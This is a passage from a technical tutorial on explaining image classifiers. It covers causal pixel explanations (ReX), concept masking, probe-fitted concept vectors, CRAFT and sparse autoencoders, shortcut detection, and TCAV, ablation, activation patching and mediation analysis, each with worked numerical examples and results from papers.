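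If the classifier can recognize the dog from either eye alone, the smallest mask that preserves the prediction contains only one eye. The smallest mask that destroys the prediction when its area is removed has to contain both. A viewer who doesn't know which kind of mask they are looking at could easily conclude from the first that the network ignores the other eye.

### Explanations from actual causality

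Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of actual causality to say when one particular event caused another, including cases with a backup cause. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) adopts a version in which a set of facts caused an outcome if three conditions hold: (1) the facts and the outcome both occurred; (2) changing the facts would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values; and (3) no smaller set of facts would do. The left eye alone fails the second condition because the classifier still predicts "dog" without it. The pair of eyes meets all three conditions, so each eye is part of a cause, which Halpern's convention also counts as a cause.

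ReX, the tool that Chockler and colleagues built on this theory, treats every pixel as a switch between visible and masked. Its explanation is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the original label when everything else is masked. The dog therefore has two explanations, one for each eye. Finding an exactly minimal set is intractable, so ReX approximates:

1. It cuts the image into four random rectangles and tests the combinations of masked and visible ones.
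2. It subdivides the rectangles that matter. If two are needed together, it keeps one visible while it divides the other.
3. It repeats this from other random starting cuts, typically 20 in all, and averages the results into a ranking of pixels.
4. It adds pixels to a masked image in that order until the label returns.

One example is an image of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle. After one round the map is crude, but with more rounds it develops two peaks, one on either side of the person. The rear tyre alone is enough for the classifier to predict "bus", but the front tyre is enough only together with a sliver of the rear one.

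The ranking uses a number called responsibility, which has two definitions that give opposite answers. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) defines it as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other features that must be changed before changing this one alters the output. Each eye then has a responsibility of 1/2 when either eye suffices, and 1 when both are needed. Chockler and colleagues define sufficient responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation containing the pixel. If each eye is treated as one unit, this gives 1 when either eye suffices and 1/2 when both are needed. But their printed rule for computing it counts how many other parts must be hidden before this one makes a difference, which matches the first definition. Before comparing responsibilities across images, it helps to check which definition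 the software uses.

ReX explanations are small, on average 3% to 5% of the image, but the remaining pixels can still affect the classifier's confidence. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, a ResNet-50 classified an image of a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. The sufficient pixels alone reproduced the label with a confidence of 0.04, which can be enough to come first among 1,000 classes. Restoring the original confidence took 82% of the image. Across their experiments, the large difference in size between the methods' explanations nearly disappeared under this stricter requirement, which took on average 53% of the image when ReX ranked the pixels, 54% with LIME and 59% with Grad-CAM.

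A set of pixels that is sufficient for a label can also stop being sufficient when more of the real picture is added. One set was enough for "ladybug", but adding 10 or 20 more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both numbers) changed the label to a young newt. These results come from images with almost every pixel set to zero, and *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which also uses ReX, acknowledges that virtually every altered image the tool creates is unlike the training data. The theory defines a cause precisely, but it doesn't settle which replacement value to use.

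### Hiding a named concept

All these methods return regions, and a person still has to identify what is in them. Hide and Seek, a method by Tokas and colleagues, instead starts with a named concept, such as "smiling", and measures how much it contributes to a class, such as "male". It relies on SigLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions, which turns a picture and a phrase describing it into vectors that point in similar directions.

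SigLIP converts the phrase into a vector. The researchers subtract the average vector of many unrelated words, then remove the overlap between the vectors of all the concepts on their list. They retrieve the 50 images whose vectors are most similar to the concept's. In each image, they select the patches whose similarity to the concept is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 7% of the patches.

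The method then tries seven fills to hide the selected patches: blur, black, white, mean colour, complementary hues, noise, and blurred noise. It subtracts SigLIP's vector for each filled image from its vector for the original, and keeps the fill whose difference aligns most closely with the concept vector. This choice doesn't use the classifier under study, so it doesn't simply favour the fill with the biggest effect on that classifier. But the intervention may differ between images, with black used for one and a change of hue for the next.

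The effect for one image is the probability of the class on the original minus its probability on the filled version. For a whole dataset, the researchers average the 50 effects and divide by their standard deviation, to penalise concepts whose effects vary widely between images. The resulting score does not measure the size of the effect. If hiding a concept lowers the probability by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the concept scores 2. It outranks a concept that lowers the probability by 0.30 on average when hidden, with a standard deviation of 0.30, which scores 1.

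To test the method, Tokas and colleagues used CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, with 26 concepts and the classes "male" and "attractive", and COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday scenes, with 103 concepts and 20 classes. For the ground truth they blacked out each concept's annotated or automatically outlined region and averaged the drop in probability over 100 images. They compared Hide and Seek with TCAV, which measures how sensitive the output is to a concept vector inside the network, and with PCBM, which trains a simple concept-based model to imitate the classifier and reads off its weights. The table gives rank correlations with the ground truth, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation:

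| Dataset and classifier | Hide and Seek | TCAV | Best PCBM version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 0.615 | 0.319 | 0.208 |
| CelebA, vision transformer | 0.507 | 0.213 | 0.197 |
| CelebA, ConvNeXt | 0.421 | 0.192 | 0.291 |
| COCO-Stuff, ResNet-18 | 0.315 | 0.030 | 0.168 |
| COCO-Stuff, vision transformer | 0.342 | 0.085 | 0.211 |
| COCO-Stuff, ConvNeXt | 0.257 | 0.117 | 0.214 |

Hide and Seek leads in every row. The researchers concede that one might suspect its scores are inflated because their ground truth also comes from masking, and this suspicion is fair. TCAV and PCBM measure something else, so their low correlations don't prove them wrong about the network. The low correlation between two masking procedures applied to the same classifier, only about 0.3 on COCO-Stuff, is more telling. The procedures differ in the images, the outlines, the fill and the division by the standard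 deviation, and together these differences are evidently enough to reorder most of the list.

Tokas and colleagues responded to this suspicion by planting a shortcut. They added a block of solid colour, with a different colour for each class, to a growing share of the training images, from none to all in steps of 10%, and trained a classifier at each step. As classifiers come to depend on the block, the scores of real concepts should shrink. The average size of Hide and Seek's scores correlated with the classifiers' accuracy as expected, at 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, and no version of PCBM had a positive correlation on both datasets. According to the paper's text, the correlation is with accuracy on images without the block, over 4 classifiers, but according to the results caption, it is with the gap between accuracy without and with the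 block, over 11. Both quantities should fall as dependence on the block grows, so the sign of the correlation means the same thing in either case.

This is better evidence than the rank correlations, but it supports a narrower claim, that the scores of real concepts fall when a network stops using them. The coloured block was not on the list of concepts, so the test did not check whether Hide and Seek could find it. A user who hadn't thought of the block would see low scores for every listed concept and no indication of the cause. The scores may also have fallen because a classifier that has learned to rely on the block responds less to any change in an image without one.

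The hidden region also contains more than the named concept. To hide a smile, the method hides the mouth, along with the lips, any lipstick and perhaps part of a moustache. If the probability of "male" then changes, any of these could be responsible. Making the concept vectors distinct doesn't help much, because "smiling" and "wearing lipstick" occupy the same patches, and hiding those patches with the same fill has the same effect whatever the concept is called. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the method isolates a concept, and that it doesn't apply to anything without a location, such as lighting. Measuring the effect of the smile itself would require a generative edit that changes the expression and leaves the rest of the mouth as it was.

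## Obtaining candidate concepts

Two properties that share a region of an image, such as smiling and wearing lipstick, may still be represented separately in the activations for that region. In a layer with 2,048 feature maps, each cell has 2,048 activations, and each property can correspond to a different combination of them. An analyst who has a concept vector for one of these combinations can change the concept inside the network without changing the pixels, but they first need a list of vectors to try.

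The analyst can name concepts and fit a vector to each. This suits a question they already have, such as whether the classifier uses water as a cue. They can also extract recurring patterns from the activations and then work out what the patterns represent, which may reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to name. Either way, the analyst has to measure whether the vectors affect a class score.

### Fitting a vector to a named concept

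To fit a vector for "building", the analyst collects images with and without buildings, runs them through the classifier and records the activations *z* of one layer. The analyst then usually trains a linear classifier, or probe, on these activations. Logistic regression, for example, fits weights *v* and an offset *b* to make *v* · *z* + *b* positive for images with buildings and negative for the others. The concept vector is *v*. TCAV, whose score the next section explains, made this approach popular in 2018.

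The alternative is to subtract the average activations of the images without buildings from the average of those with them. Suppose a layer had only two units, and their average activations were (6, 4) for images with buildings and (2, 3) for images without. The concept vector is then (4, 1). Its dot products with the two averages are 28 and 11, so the midpoint, 19.5, can serve as a cut-off. A new image with activations (5, 2) gives 22, which is above the cut-off, so it counts as containing a building.

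In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well such vectors match their concepts. They trained a probe for each of 148 kinds of object on a late layer of a ResNet-50, using 50 positive and 50 negative images per probe. The layer has 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, or about 100,000 activations per image, so a probe can separate 100 images in many ways. All 148 probes separated their training images perfectly.

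A probe's accuracy on new images is also an unreliable sign that it has learned the concept. For each concept, the researchers collected images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing the object, and trained a second probe to distinguish them from other images without the object. Although its training set contained no examples of the concept, the second probe recognised the concept in new images with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the original probe. The two probes' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

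Part of this similarity follows from the design, because the first probe selected the images for the second. The wrongly accepted images may also share real parts with the target, as a cow does with a horse. A more direct test replaced the background of each test image with a random image that lacked the concept. The table gives the results for both fitting methods and for a third, which uses object outlines. "Pooled" means the probe has one weight per feature map instead of one per cell. The last column is the share of a probe's positive evidence that comes from cells on the object.

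| Fitting method | Accuracy | Accuracy on random backgrounds | Evidence on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Linear classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Difference of means, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| Outlines, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

Guessing gives 50%, so on random backgrounds the two standard methods are barely better than chance. Pasting may account for some of the drop, since it produces unfamiliar pictures. But the probes fitted to outlines did better on the same pictures, which suggests the standard probes relied on the background. The shares in the last column depend on the size of the objects, so only the differences between rows are informative.

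A map of where a probe finds its evidence can show what the probe responds to. The probe for "building" often responded to an upper corner of the image. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the corner is a cue for sky, and therefore for an outdoor scene. However, a sky detector should respond to the whole sky, so they also suspect that the network can locate the corner from the padding that convolutional layers add around an image. Pooling made the pattern much less common but didn't eliminate it.

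A probe fitted to outlines has to predict whether each cell of the feature maps is on the object, using the weighted sum of activations at that cell. The targets come from a mask of the object, shrunk to the size of the feature maps. For "car", the standard probe responded to roads, vegetation and wheels, and the outline probe to shiny metal. Someone has to supply the masks, and the method favours textures over the parts that distinguish one object from another. It also can't be used for a concept with no location, such as greyscale. Averaging the pooled classifier vector with the pooled outline vector kept accuracy at 84.8% and raised accuracy on random backgrounds to 58.6%, so it is a reasonable compromise where masks exist.

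Where they don't, the choice of example images matters most. *SwordBench*'s vectors for land and water improved once both sets of images showed the same type of bird, and the same precaution applies to any concept with a typical setting. Extra images help a linear classifier more than they help a difference of means, because the classifier can adjust to counterexamples. If 99 of 100 horse images show grass, the one image of a horse on a beach hardly changes the average. With only a few dozen images, the difference of means is safer.

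### From clusters to factors

ACE, a method from 2019, found concepts without needing them named in advance. It cut images of one class into segments, enlarged each segment to the input size, filled the space around it with a fixed value and recorded the activations. It then clustered the activations and treated each group of similar segments as a concept, removing groups that looked like outliers, such as those found in only one image. The fill could bias the activations, as in the occlusion tests described earlier, and each segment could belong to only one group, even if it showed both plumage and water.

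*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes clustering as a special case of approximating the activations as coefficients multiplied by concept vectors. In clustering, each segment has one coefficient of 1 and the rest are 0. Principal component analysis instead requires the concept vectors to be at right angles to one another. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires both coefficients and vectors to be zero or positive, so concepts can add to one another but never cancel.

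Take three image crops and a layer with three units. Let the concept vectors, the rows of a matrix W, be (2, 0, 1) for water and (0, 3, 1) for plumage. The matrix U holds the coefficients, and A is approximately U times W:

| Crop | Activations (A) | Water coefficient | Plumage coefficient | Rebuilt (U × W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open lake | 4, 0, 2 | 2 | 0 | 4, 0, 2 |
| Close-up of a wing | 0, 3, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 3, 1 |
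| Bird on a lake | 2, 3, 3 | 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 2 |

The third crop combines both concepts, which clustering would not allow. Its last activation is 3 but the rebuilt value is 2, so the squared error is 1. With W fixed, the best coefficients for this crop are about 1.18 and 1.08, which reduce the error to 0.73. The algorithm starts with both matrices unknown and alternates between improving U with W fixed and W with U fixed. It reaches a solution that small changes can't improve, but another starting point may lead to a different one.

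### CRAFT

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) built a complete method on this factorisation. To explain a class, they gather the images that the network assigns to it, whatever their true label, because they also want to understand the network's mistakes. They cut random crops from these images and enlarge them to the input size. Cropping needs no fill, and most modern networks were already trained on crops. The activations of a late layer, averaged over all cells, form the matrix A. After the factorisation, the crops with the highest coefficients for each concept show what it looks like. For the class "chain saw" in a ResNet-50, the concepts appear to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

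Late layers tend to merge everything that belongs to a class, so a concept found there can be a mixture. CRAFT therefore includes a recursive step that takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for the unclear concept, records their activations at an earlier layer and factorises those into sub-concepts. To test whether this helps, Fel and colleagues asked people to find the one crop in five that came from a different concept. With sub-concepts, the success rate rose from 61% to 67% among 37 laypeople and from 70% to 75% among 36 machine-learning experts, though the experts' improvement could easily be chance. When asked whether the sub-concept or its parent better matched a crop, both groups chose the sub-concept about three times in four.

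The next step ranks the concepts. CRAFT multiplies every concept's coefficient by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network and records the output *Y*. After many repetitions, it computes the total Sobol index of each concept *i*:

S(i) = average of [variance of *Y* when only concept *i* varies] / [variance of *Y* when all concepts vary].

The average is over the settings of the other concepts. In the earlier toy model, where the score is 3 × (bird shape) + 2 × (water), the index is 9/13, or 0.69, for bird shape, 4/13, or 0.31, for water, and 0 for reeds. If the score were instead bird shape multiplied by water, those two concepts would each have an index of 0.57. The indices then add up to more than 1 because an interaction counts toward the index of every concept involved. The index also doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers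 the score. If water lowered the score by 2 instead of raising it, its index would still be 0.31, so a high rank doesn't mean that a concept supports the class.

On more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores. This favours the Sobol ranking, but the test resembles the procedure that produced it, since both shrink coefficients towards zero.

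The last step locates a concept in the image. It requires the rate at which the concept's coefficient changes with each pixel. The path from pixels to activations is an ordinary gradient, but the coefficients are the solution of an optimisation problem, and there is no single formula to differentiate. CRAFT differentiates the conditions that the best solution must satisfy instead. When all the coefficients *u* are positive, the condition is

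*u* × (W Wᵀ) = *a* × Wᵀ,

where *a* is the activations and Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged. If the activations change slightly, the coefficients must change so that the equation still holds, and solving for that change gives the gradient. For the crop of the bird on the lake, raising the first activation by 1 raises the water coefficient by 0.41 and lowers the plumage coefficient by 0.04. A coefficient that the constraint holds at zero normally stays there under a small change. Multiplying by the gradient from pixels to activations then allows Grad-CAM and similar methods to draw a map for the concept. This map shows where the network registers the concept, which is a different question from how much the concept adds to the class score. Visual-TCAV and ConEx, described in the section on drawing, produce concept maps in other ways.

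A ResNet-50 classified an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts CRAFT identified were "dirt", located on the ground, and "ski pants", located on the space suit. An ordinary heatmap would not have shown what the network detected there. CRAFT's explanations also helped people predict the output of a biased husky-or-wolf classifier. By the third session, participants were 95.5% accurate with CRAFT, 84.1% with Grad-CAM, 72.7% with ACE and 62.9% without explanations. For red foxes and kit foxes, however, participants did worse with CRAFT's explanations than without any (49.4% against 58.8%).

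### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds activations from coefficients and concept vectors, but a trained encoder computes the coefficients. Usually there are several times as many concepts as the layer has units, so that two properties sharing a unit can each have their own. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, train theirs on the layer before a classifier's output by minimising

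average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × average of (|h₁| + |h₂| + …),

where x is the original activations, x̂ the rebuilt ones and the h's the coefficients. The second term is the sparsity loss, and λ is 0.7. A code that uses one concept at strength 1 and leaves an error of 0.2 costs 0.9. A code that uses three concepts at strength 0.5 and leaves an error of only 0.1 costs 1.15, so training favours the first. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps the *k* largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active concepts directly.

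The main advantage of an autoencoder over NMF is scale, because it learns from small batches, while NMF usually processes the whole matrix at once. *Archetypal SAE* trained its autoencoders on ImageNet, with more than 250 million patch activations per pass. From DINOv2, a vision transformer, it extracted concepts that few people would have thought to list, including the shadows of dogs and one that responds to barbers but not to their customers. Ordinary NMF cannot be applied to these activations because it requires values of zero or more, and a transformer's activations can be negative. Variants such as Semi-NMF relax that requirement.

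Ahsan and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for a known shortcut. They correlated each coefficient with the presence of the shortcut in a few labelled images, zeroed the 1% of coefficients with the highest correlations, and passed the rebuilt activations to the unchanged output layer. On Waterbirds, with 25 labelled images from each of the four groups, a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 83.3%. With AlexNet, an older network, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.2% to 41.2%, while retraining the last layer on the same number of labels reached 58.4%.

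The correlation only selects candidate concepts. The evidence that the network used them is the change in accuracy after muting. This evidence is not very specific, because accuracy stayed about level until Ahsan and colleagues had muted over 70% of the coefficients. A few of the muted concepts carried the background information, but the result doesn't show which ones.

### Layer, number, error and stability

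Comparing layers on random backgrounds or with maps of the evidence makes more sense than choosing the layer where a probe is most accurate, which is usually a late one. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found several late layers where moving the activations along the "dog" vector did not particularly favour the dog classes, and they attribute this to vectors that don't match the concept.

The number of concepts and the size of the crops determine how finely the method divides the image. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) varied both in factorisations of a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds. Crops of about 50 pixels and at least ten concepts worked best for obtaining a concept whose typical crops showed mostly background. Too few concepts may leave the background without its own, and too many can spread its evidence over several vectors.

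Whatever the concepts fail to rebuild remains outside the analysis, though the classifier may still use it. A low error therefore matters, but so does getting the same concepts from a second run. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues measured both on DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts. They matched the concept vectors of runs with different random seeds as well as possible and averaged the cosine similarities:

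| Method | Variance rebuilt | Stability across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Sparse autoencoder with the sparsity loss | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The last row is their proposed remedy, which keeps each concept vector close to a weighted average of real activations. It appears to combine the strengths of the others. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) attribute the improvement to a shared starting point. The archetypal runs all begin with the same concept vectors, so they agree perfectly before training. Brzozowski and Chung used DINOv2 activations for rabbit images to measure the distance between the final vectors of two runs, where lower is more stable. The distance was 0.433 for plain autoencoders with random starts, 0.243 for archetypal ones, and 0.068 for plain ones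 that shared a starting point.

This shows that starting runs from the same vectors can produce the agreement without the archetypal constraint. It is less certain whether the constraint also helps runs with different starting vectors converge in vision models, because the researchers tested this only on a small language model, where the constraint slowed convergence. Agreement between seeds is evidence for a concept only if the runs began with different vectors.

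Extracted concepts also need names, and a person naming them from the crops may see what they expect. Vitry and colleagues reduce this risk by using a separate open-vocabulary image classifier to label the 100 crops that activate a concept most. For a background concept in the "landbird" class, the top labels included "bamboo" and "lesser bullrush", but also "damselfly". The researchers treat such labels as a summary, not as the truth.

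### Finding a shortcut without labels for it

Ahsan and colleagues needed to know the shortcut in advance. Vitry and colleagues need only images with ordinary class labels, and they use the classifier's errors to look for the shortcut. A waterbird misclassified as a landbird probably lacks the shortcut, since it must have a waterbird's own features, while a landbird misclassified as a waterbird probably has it. The concept that would correct both kinds of error is therefore a candidate for the shortcut.

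The method first factorises the activations of crops for each class, as CRAFT does. For each misclassified image, it computes the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the activations and moves the activations one step in the direction that lowers the loss. It then recomputes the coefficients and checks which concepts have switched on or off. A concept's bias score for "waterbird" is the average of two rates:

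- how often the step switches the concept on in missed waterbirds, minus how often it switches it off
- how often the step switches the concept off in landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, minus how often it switches it on.

If the net rates for "sea" are 70% and 60%, its score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts above 0.55. On Waterbirds, the typical crops of flagged concepts averaged more than 80% background.

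To test whether the classifier used the flagged concepts, they subtracted those concepts from the activations, rescaled the activation vector to its original length and ran the output layer. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 45.9% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%, so the gain depended on which concepts they removed.

The results on CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the known shortcut was gender, are harder to interpret. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but random removal gave 45.4% with a standard error of 17.9 points, which is too imprecise for a useful comparison. The flagged concepts correlated only weakly with gender and seemed to represent the shape and length of hair. Gender affects many parts of a face, and a method that learns from small crops may split it into several concepts.

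The reasoning about errors can also fail. If the network misses a waterbird because a branch hides its bill, the step may switch on the bill concept, even though the bill isn't a shortcut. The threshold is another weakness. Vitry and colleagues could train a network without any shortcut on coloured digits, and they report that no concept scored above 0.7 there, but this doesn't rule out false alarms between 0.55 and 0.7. If a classifier makes few errors on the available images, the method has little data to use, and they suggest collecting harder test images.

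## Measuring how much a concept moves the output

An analyst can use a concept vector to estimate how the class score would change if the concept were more or less present in the network's activations. The quickest method uses gradients and doesn't change the activations. Changing the activations and running the remaining layers gives better evidence, but the result then depends on what replaces the old values, as it does with pixels.

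### The TCAV score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start with a concept vector *v* of length 1. For every image of a class, they compute the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the class score *h* changes as the activations *a* move in the direction of *v*:

S = ∇h(a) · v.

If the gradient is (3, −1) and *v* is (0.8, 0.6), S is 1.8, so a step of 0.1 towards the concept raises the score by about 0.18. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive.

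Even a random set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues refit the vector many times, typically 500, against different random images, and use a t-test to check that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, "dotted" scored high for zebras, but the test rejected it. A small effect can still pass. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.2, an average score of 0.53 would be enough.

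The TCAV score also leaves out the size of the slopes. Suppose one concept has a slope of 0.01 on all 100 images of a class, and another has a slope of 5 on 60 images and −0.01 on the other 40. The first gets a TCAV score of 1 and the second 0.6, although the second has a far larger effect on the output for most of the images. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the magnitudes instead, but the result would still describe only the effect of a small change, as a pixel gradient does.

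TCAV did well in a test where the right answer was roughly known. Kim and colleagues wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, varying the reliability of the captions. To see how much each network used the picture, they measured its accuracy on images without captions. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers they relied on it more as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores followed both patterns. Many concepts are harder to tell apart than a picture and a caption, however. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that vectors for related concepts can be entangled, vectors from different layers can have different effects, and a vector can depend on where the concept appears in the image.

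Gradients can help choose which units to intervene on. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), Leino, Sen and colleagues measured the gradient of a class's output with respect to each of the 4,096 units in a layer of VGG16, and averaged it over images of that class. They kept the units with the strongest positive and negative averages and set the rest to zero. The reduced network recognised 71% of chain saws, compared with 14% for the full network. When they chose units by average activation instead, the reduced network recognised only 21%. They picked the number of units that gave the best result, which inflates both reduced networks' scores, but the comparison shows that a unit can respond strongly to a class without contributing much to its prediction.

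### Removing a direction

Ablation changes the activations directly. To remove a concept, the analyst subtracts the part of the activation vector that points along *v*:

a′ = a − (a · v)v.

For example, a layer with two units might have activations of (5, 2) and a "water" vector of (0.8, 0.6). The component along the vector is 5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 5.2, and subtracting 5.2 times the vector leaves activations of (0.84, −1.12). If the class score is twice the first activation plus the second, this lowers it from 12 to 0.56.

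That fall of 11.44 compares the image with a water component of zero, which may not be what the network computes for an image without water. If land images have an average component of 3, it makes more sense to lower the component from 5.2 to 3:

| Water component | Activations | Class score | Effect of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 5.2 | 5, 2 | 12 | |
| Land average, 3 | 3.24, 0.68 | 7.16 | 4.84 |
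| Zero | 0.84, −1.12 | 0.56 | 11.44 |

The analyst can also draw the component from individual land images and average the resulting scores. Because the score here is linear, this gives the same effect as using the mean component. In a deep network the two methods usually give different results, and drawing from individual images has the advantage that every component used occurred in a real image.

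If the score were instead three times the first activation minus four times the second, the ablation would leave it at 7. The water component would be just as easy to read, but the score wouldn't depend on it.

The opposite intervention adds a concept. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes a scene classifier that labelled a photograph "driveway" with 69% confidence. Removing one concept from some of the patches left the label unchanged, though it may have changed the score. Adding another concept then changed the label to "apartment building" with 22% confidence or, in a second version, "runway" with 57%.

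A small effect at one layer is weak evidence that the network ignores a concept. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Konstantinov, 2025) reports that shortcut learning is spread throughout vision networks. Shallow layers contribute mostly by encoding the misleading cue, and deep layers by losing the features the task is about. Repeating an ablation at several layers is therefore safer.

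### Patching from a matched image

Activation patching takes the replacement values from a second image, ideally one that differs only in the concept. For a waterbird on a lake, this would be the same bird on land. The analyst runs both images, copies chosen activations from one run into the other at the same layer, and lets the network finish. With a concept vector, it is possible to copy only the component along *v*:

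a′ = a + ((b − a) · v)v,

where *b* is the activations of the matched image.

Suppose "waterbird" scores 5 on the lake and 3 on land. If copying some activations from the lake run into the land run raises the land score to 4.5, the patch restores 1.5 of the 2 points, or 75%. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), a study of models that take images and text, uses a similar restoration score and patches in both directions. Copying from lake to land tests whether the activations are enough to restore the water's contribution, while copying from land to lake tests whether the contribution depends on them. The results can differ if two groups of activations carry the same information, as the two eyes did for "dog".

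For most datasets, researchers have to make the matched pairs themselves. *V-SEAM* (2025) edits attributes, objects or relations in an image. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) flips photographs horizontally for questions about left and right, and keeps only the pairs for which the model answers both versions correctly. If the model gets either version wrong, its activations might not contain the information that the patch is supposed to transfer.

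*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested nine models that answer questions about images, using pairs such as a blue banana and a yellow one. Patching only the text tokens changed at most 2% of the answers. Patching only the image tokens had nearly the full effect of patching everything in some model families, but 70% of that effect in Qwen2-VL, where some of the visual information had probably moved to the text tokens. A patch at the object's original location can therefore underestimate the object's effect. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) also warns that a weak effect at one position doesn't rule out information spread across several.

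In a plain stack of layers, patching a whole layer with another image's activations avoids mixing activations from the two images. But it is uninformative, because everything after that layer runs exactly as it did for the other image and produces the same output. Smaller patches are more specific, but they mix activations from both images.

### When a gradient can replace patching

Patching every token separately in a vision transformer with 12 layers and 197 tokens takes 2,364 extra runs per pair. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. The estimate for each activation is

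(source activation − target activation) × (gradient of the score in the target run).

This assumes that the slope in the target run stays the same all the way to the source activation. In the earlier example, the score rises with the amount of water up to 1 and then stays flat. If the target image has no water and the source image has an amount of 2, the slope at zero is 1, so the estimate is 2, while the real effect is 1. If the images are swapped, the estimate is zero because the score is flat at 2, which is also why the gradient map left the lake dark.

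In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared the estimates with real patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions, for example by exchanging "left" and "right", and measured how patching each layer changed the error in the predicted movements. The correlation between the estimates and the real effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5. When the altered instructions reversed a direction, the estimates for four layers of π0.5 were close to zero or slightly positive, but real patching gave clearly negative effects, roughly −0.05 to −0.35. Leaving out these reversals raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they don't explain the whole failure.

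These models predict movements rather than classes, so the figures don't apply to image classifiers, but they show that good agreement in one network doesn't guarantee it in another. In a classifier such as ResNet-50, the estimate is exact for the last feature maps, because only an average and a weighted sum follow them. For earlier layers, an analyst can use the estimates to choose candidates and then patch those to measure their actual effects. Patching a random sample of the low-ranked activations is also worthwhile, because an activation can have a large effect even when its estimate is near zero.

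### How much of an effect passes through a concept

Mediation analysis divides the effect of a change in the image into a part that passes through a concept and a part that doesn't. *Using Causal Analysis for Conceptual Deep Learning Explanation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) applied it to DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The concepts were findings that radiologists mention in reports, such as a blunted angle between the ribs and the diaphragm. A program extracted these findings from the reports, and a logistic regression predicted each one from the activations of a layer. The regression included a penalty that set most of its weights to zero, and the units with non-zero weights represented the concept.

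The treatment in this analysis is a change to the X-ray. A generative network produces a counterfactual image, an altered version that reverses the classifier's decision. The mediator is the set of concept units, and the outcome is the classifier's output. The researchers run both images and then combine their activations in two ways:

| Concept units from | Other units from | Example output | Change relative to the original |
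|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.8 | |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.2 | −75% (total effect) |
| Original | Counterfactual | 0.4 | −50% (direct effect) |
| Counterfactual | Original | 0.6 | −25% (indirect effect) |

The indirect effect is the effect that passes through the concept units. In the made-up example, it accounts for a third of the total. But the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. If either set of units is enough on its own for the diagnosis, both effects are zero even though the total effect is large.

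*Methods in causal inference. Part 2* traces the division of an effect into direct and indirect parts to work by James Robins and Sander Greenland in 1992. In medicine, this division depends on how a person would respond to a treatment if the mediator kept the value it would have had without the treatment, which *A classical regression framework for mediation analysis* points out can never be observed. A network can be run with its input changed and the mediator held at its original value, so the indirect effect can be measured.

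Singla and colleagues reported total effects of 0.97 for an enlarged heart, 0.89 for fluid around the lungs and 0.96 for fluid in the lungs, so the generated images reversed most decisions. The indirect effects were largest in the third of the network's four blocks, and randomly chosen units had little effect. For each diagnosis, the ten concepts with the largest indirect effects were also TCAV's top ten, in a somewhat different order, so TCAV would have selected the same concepts for this classifier with less work.

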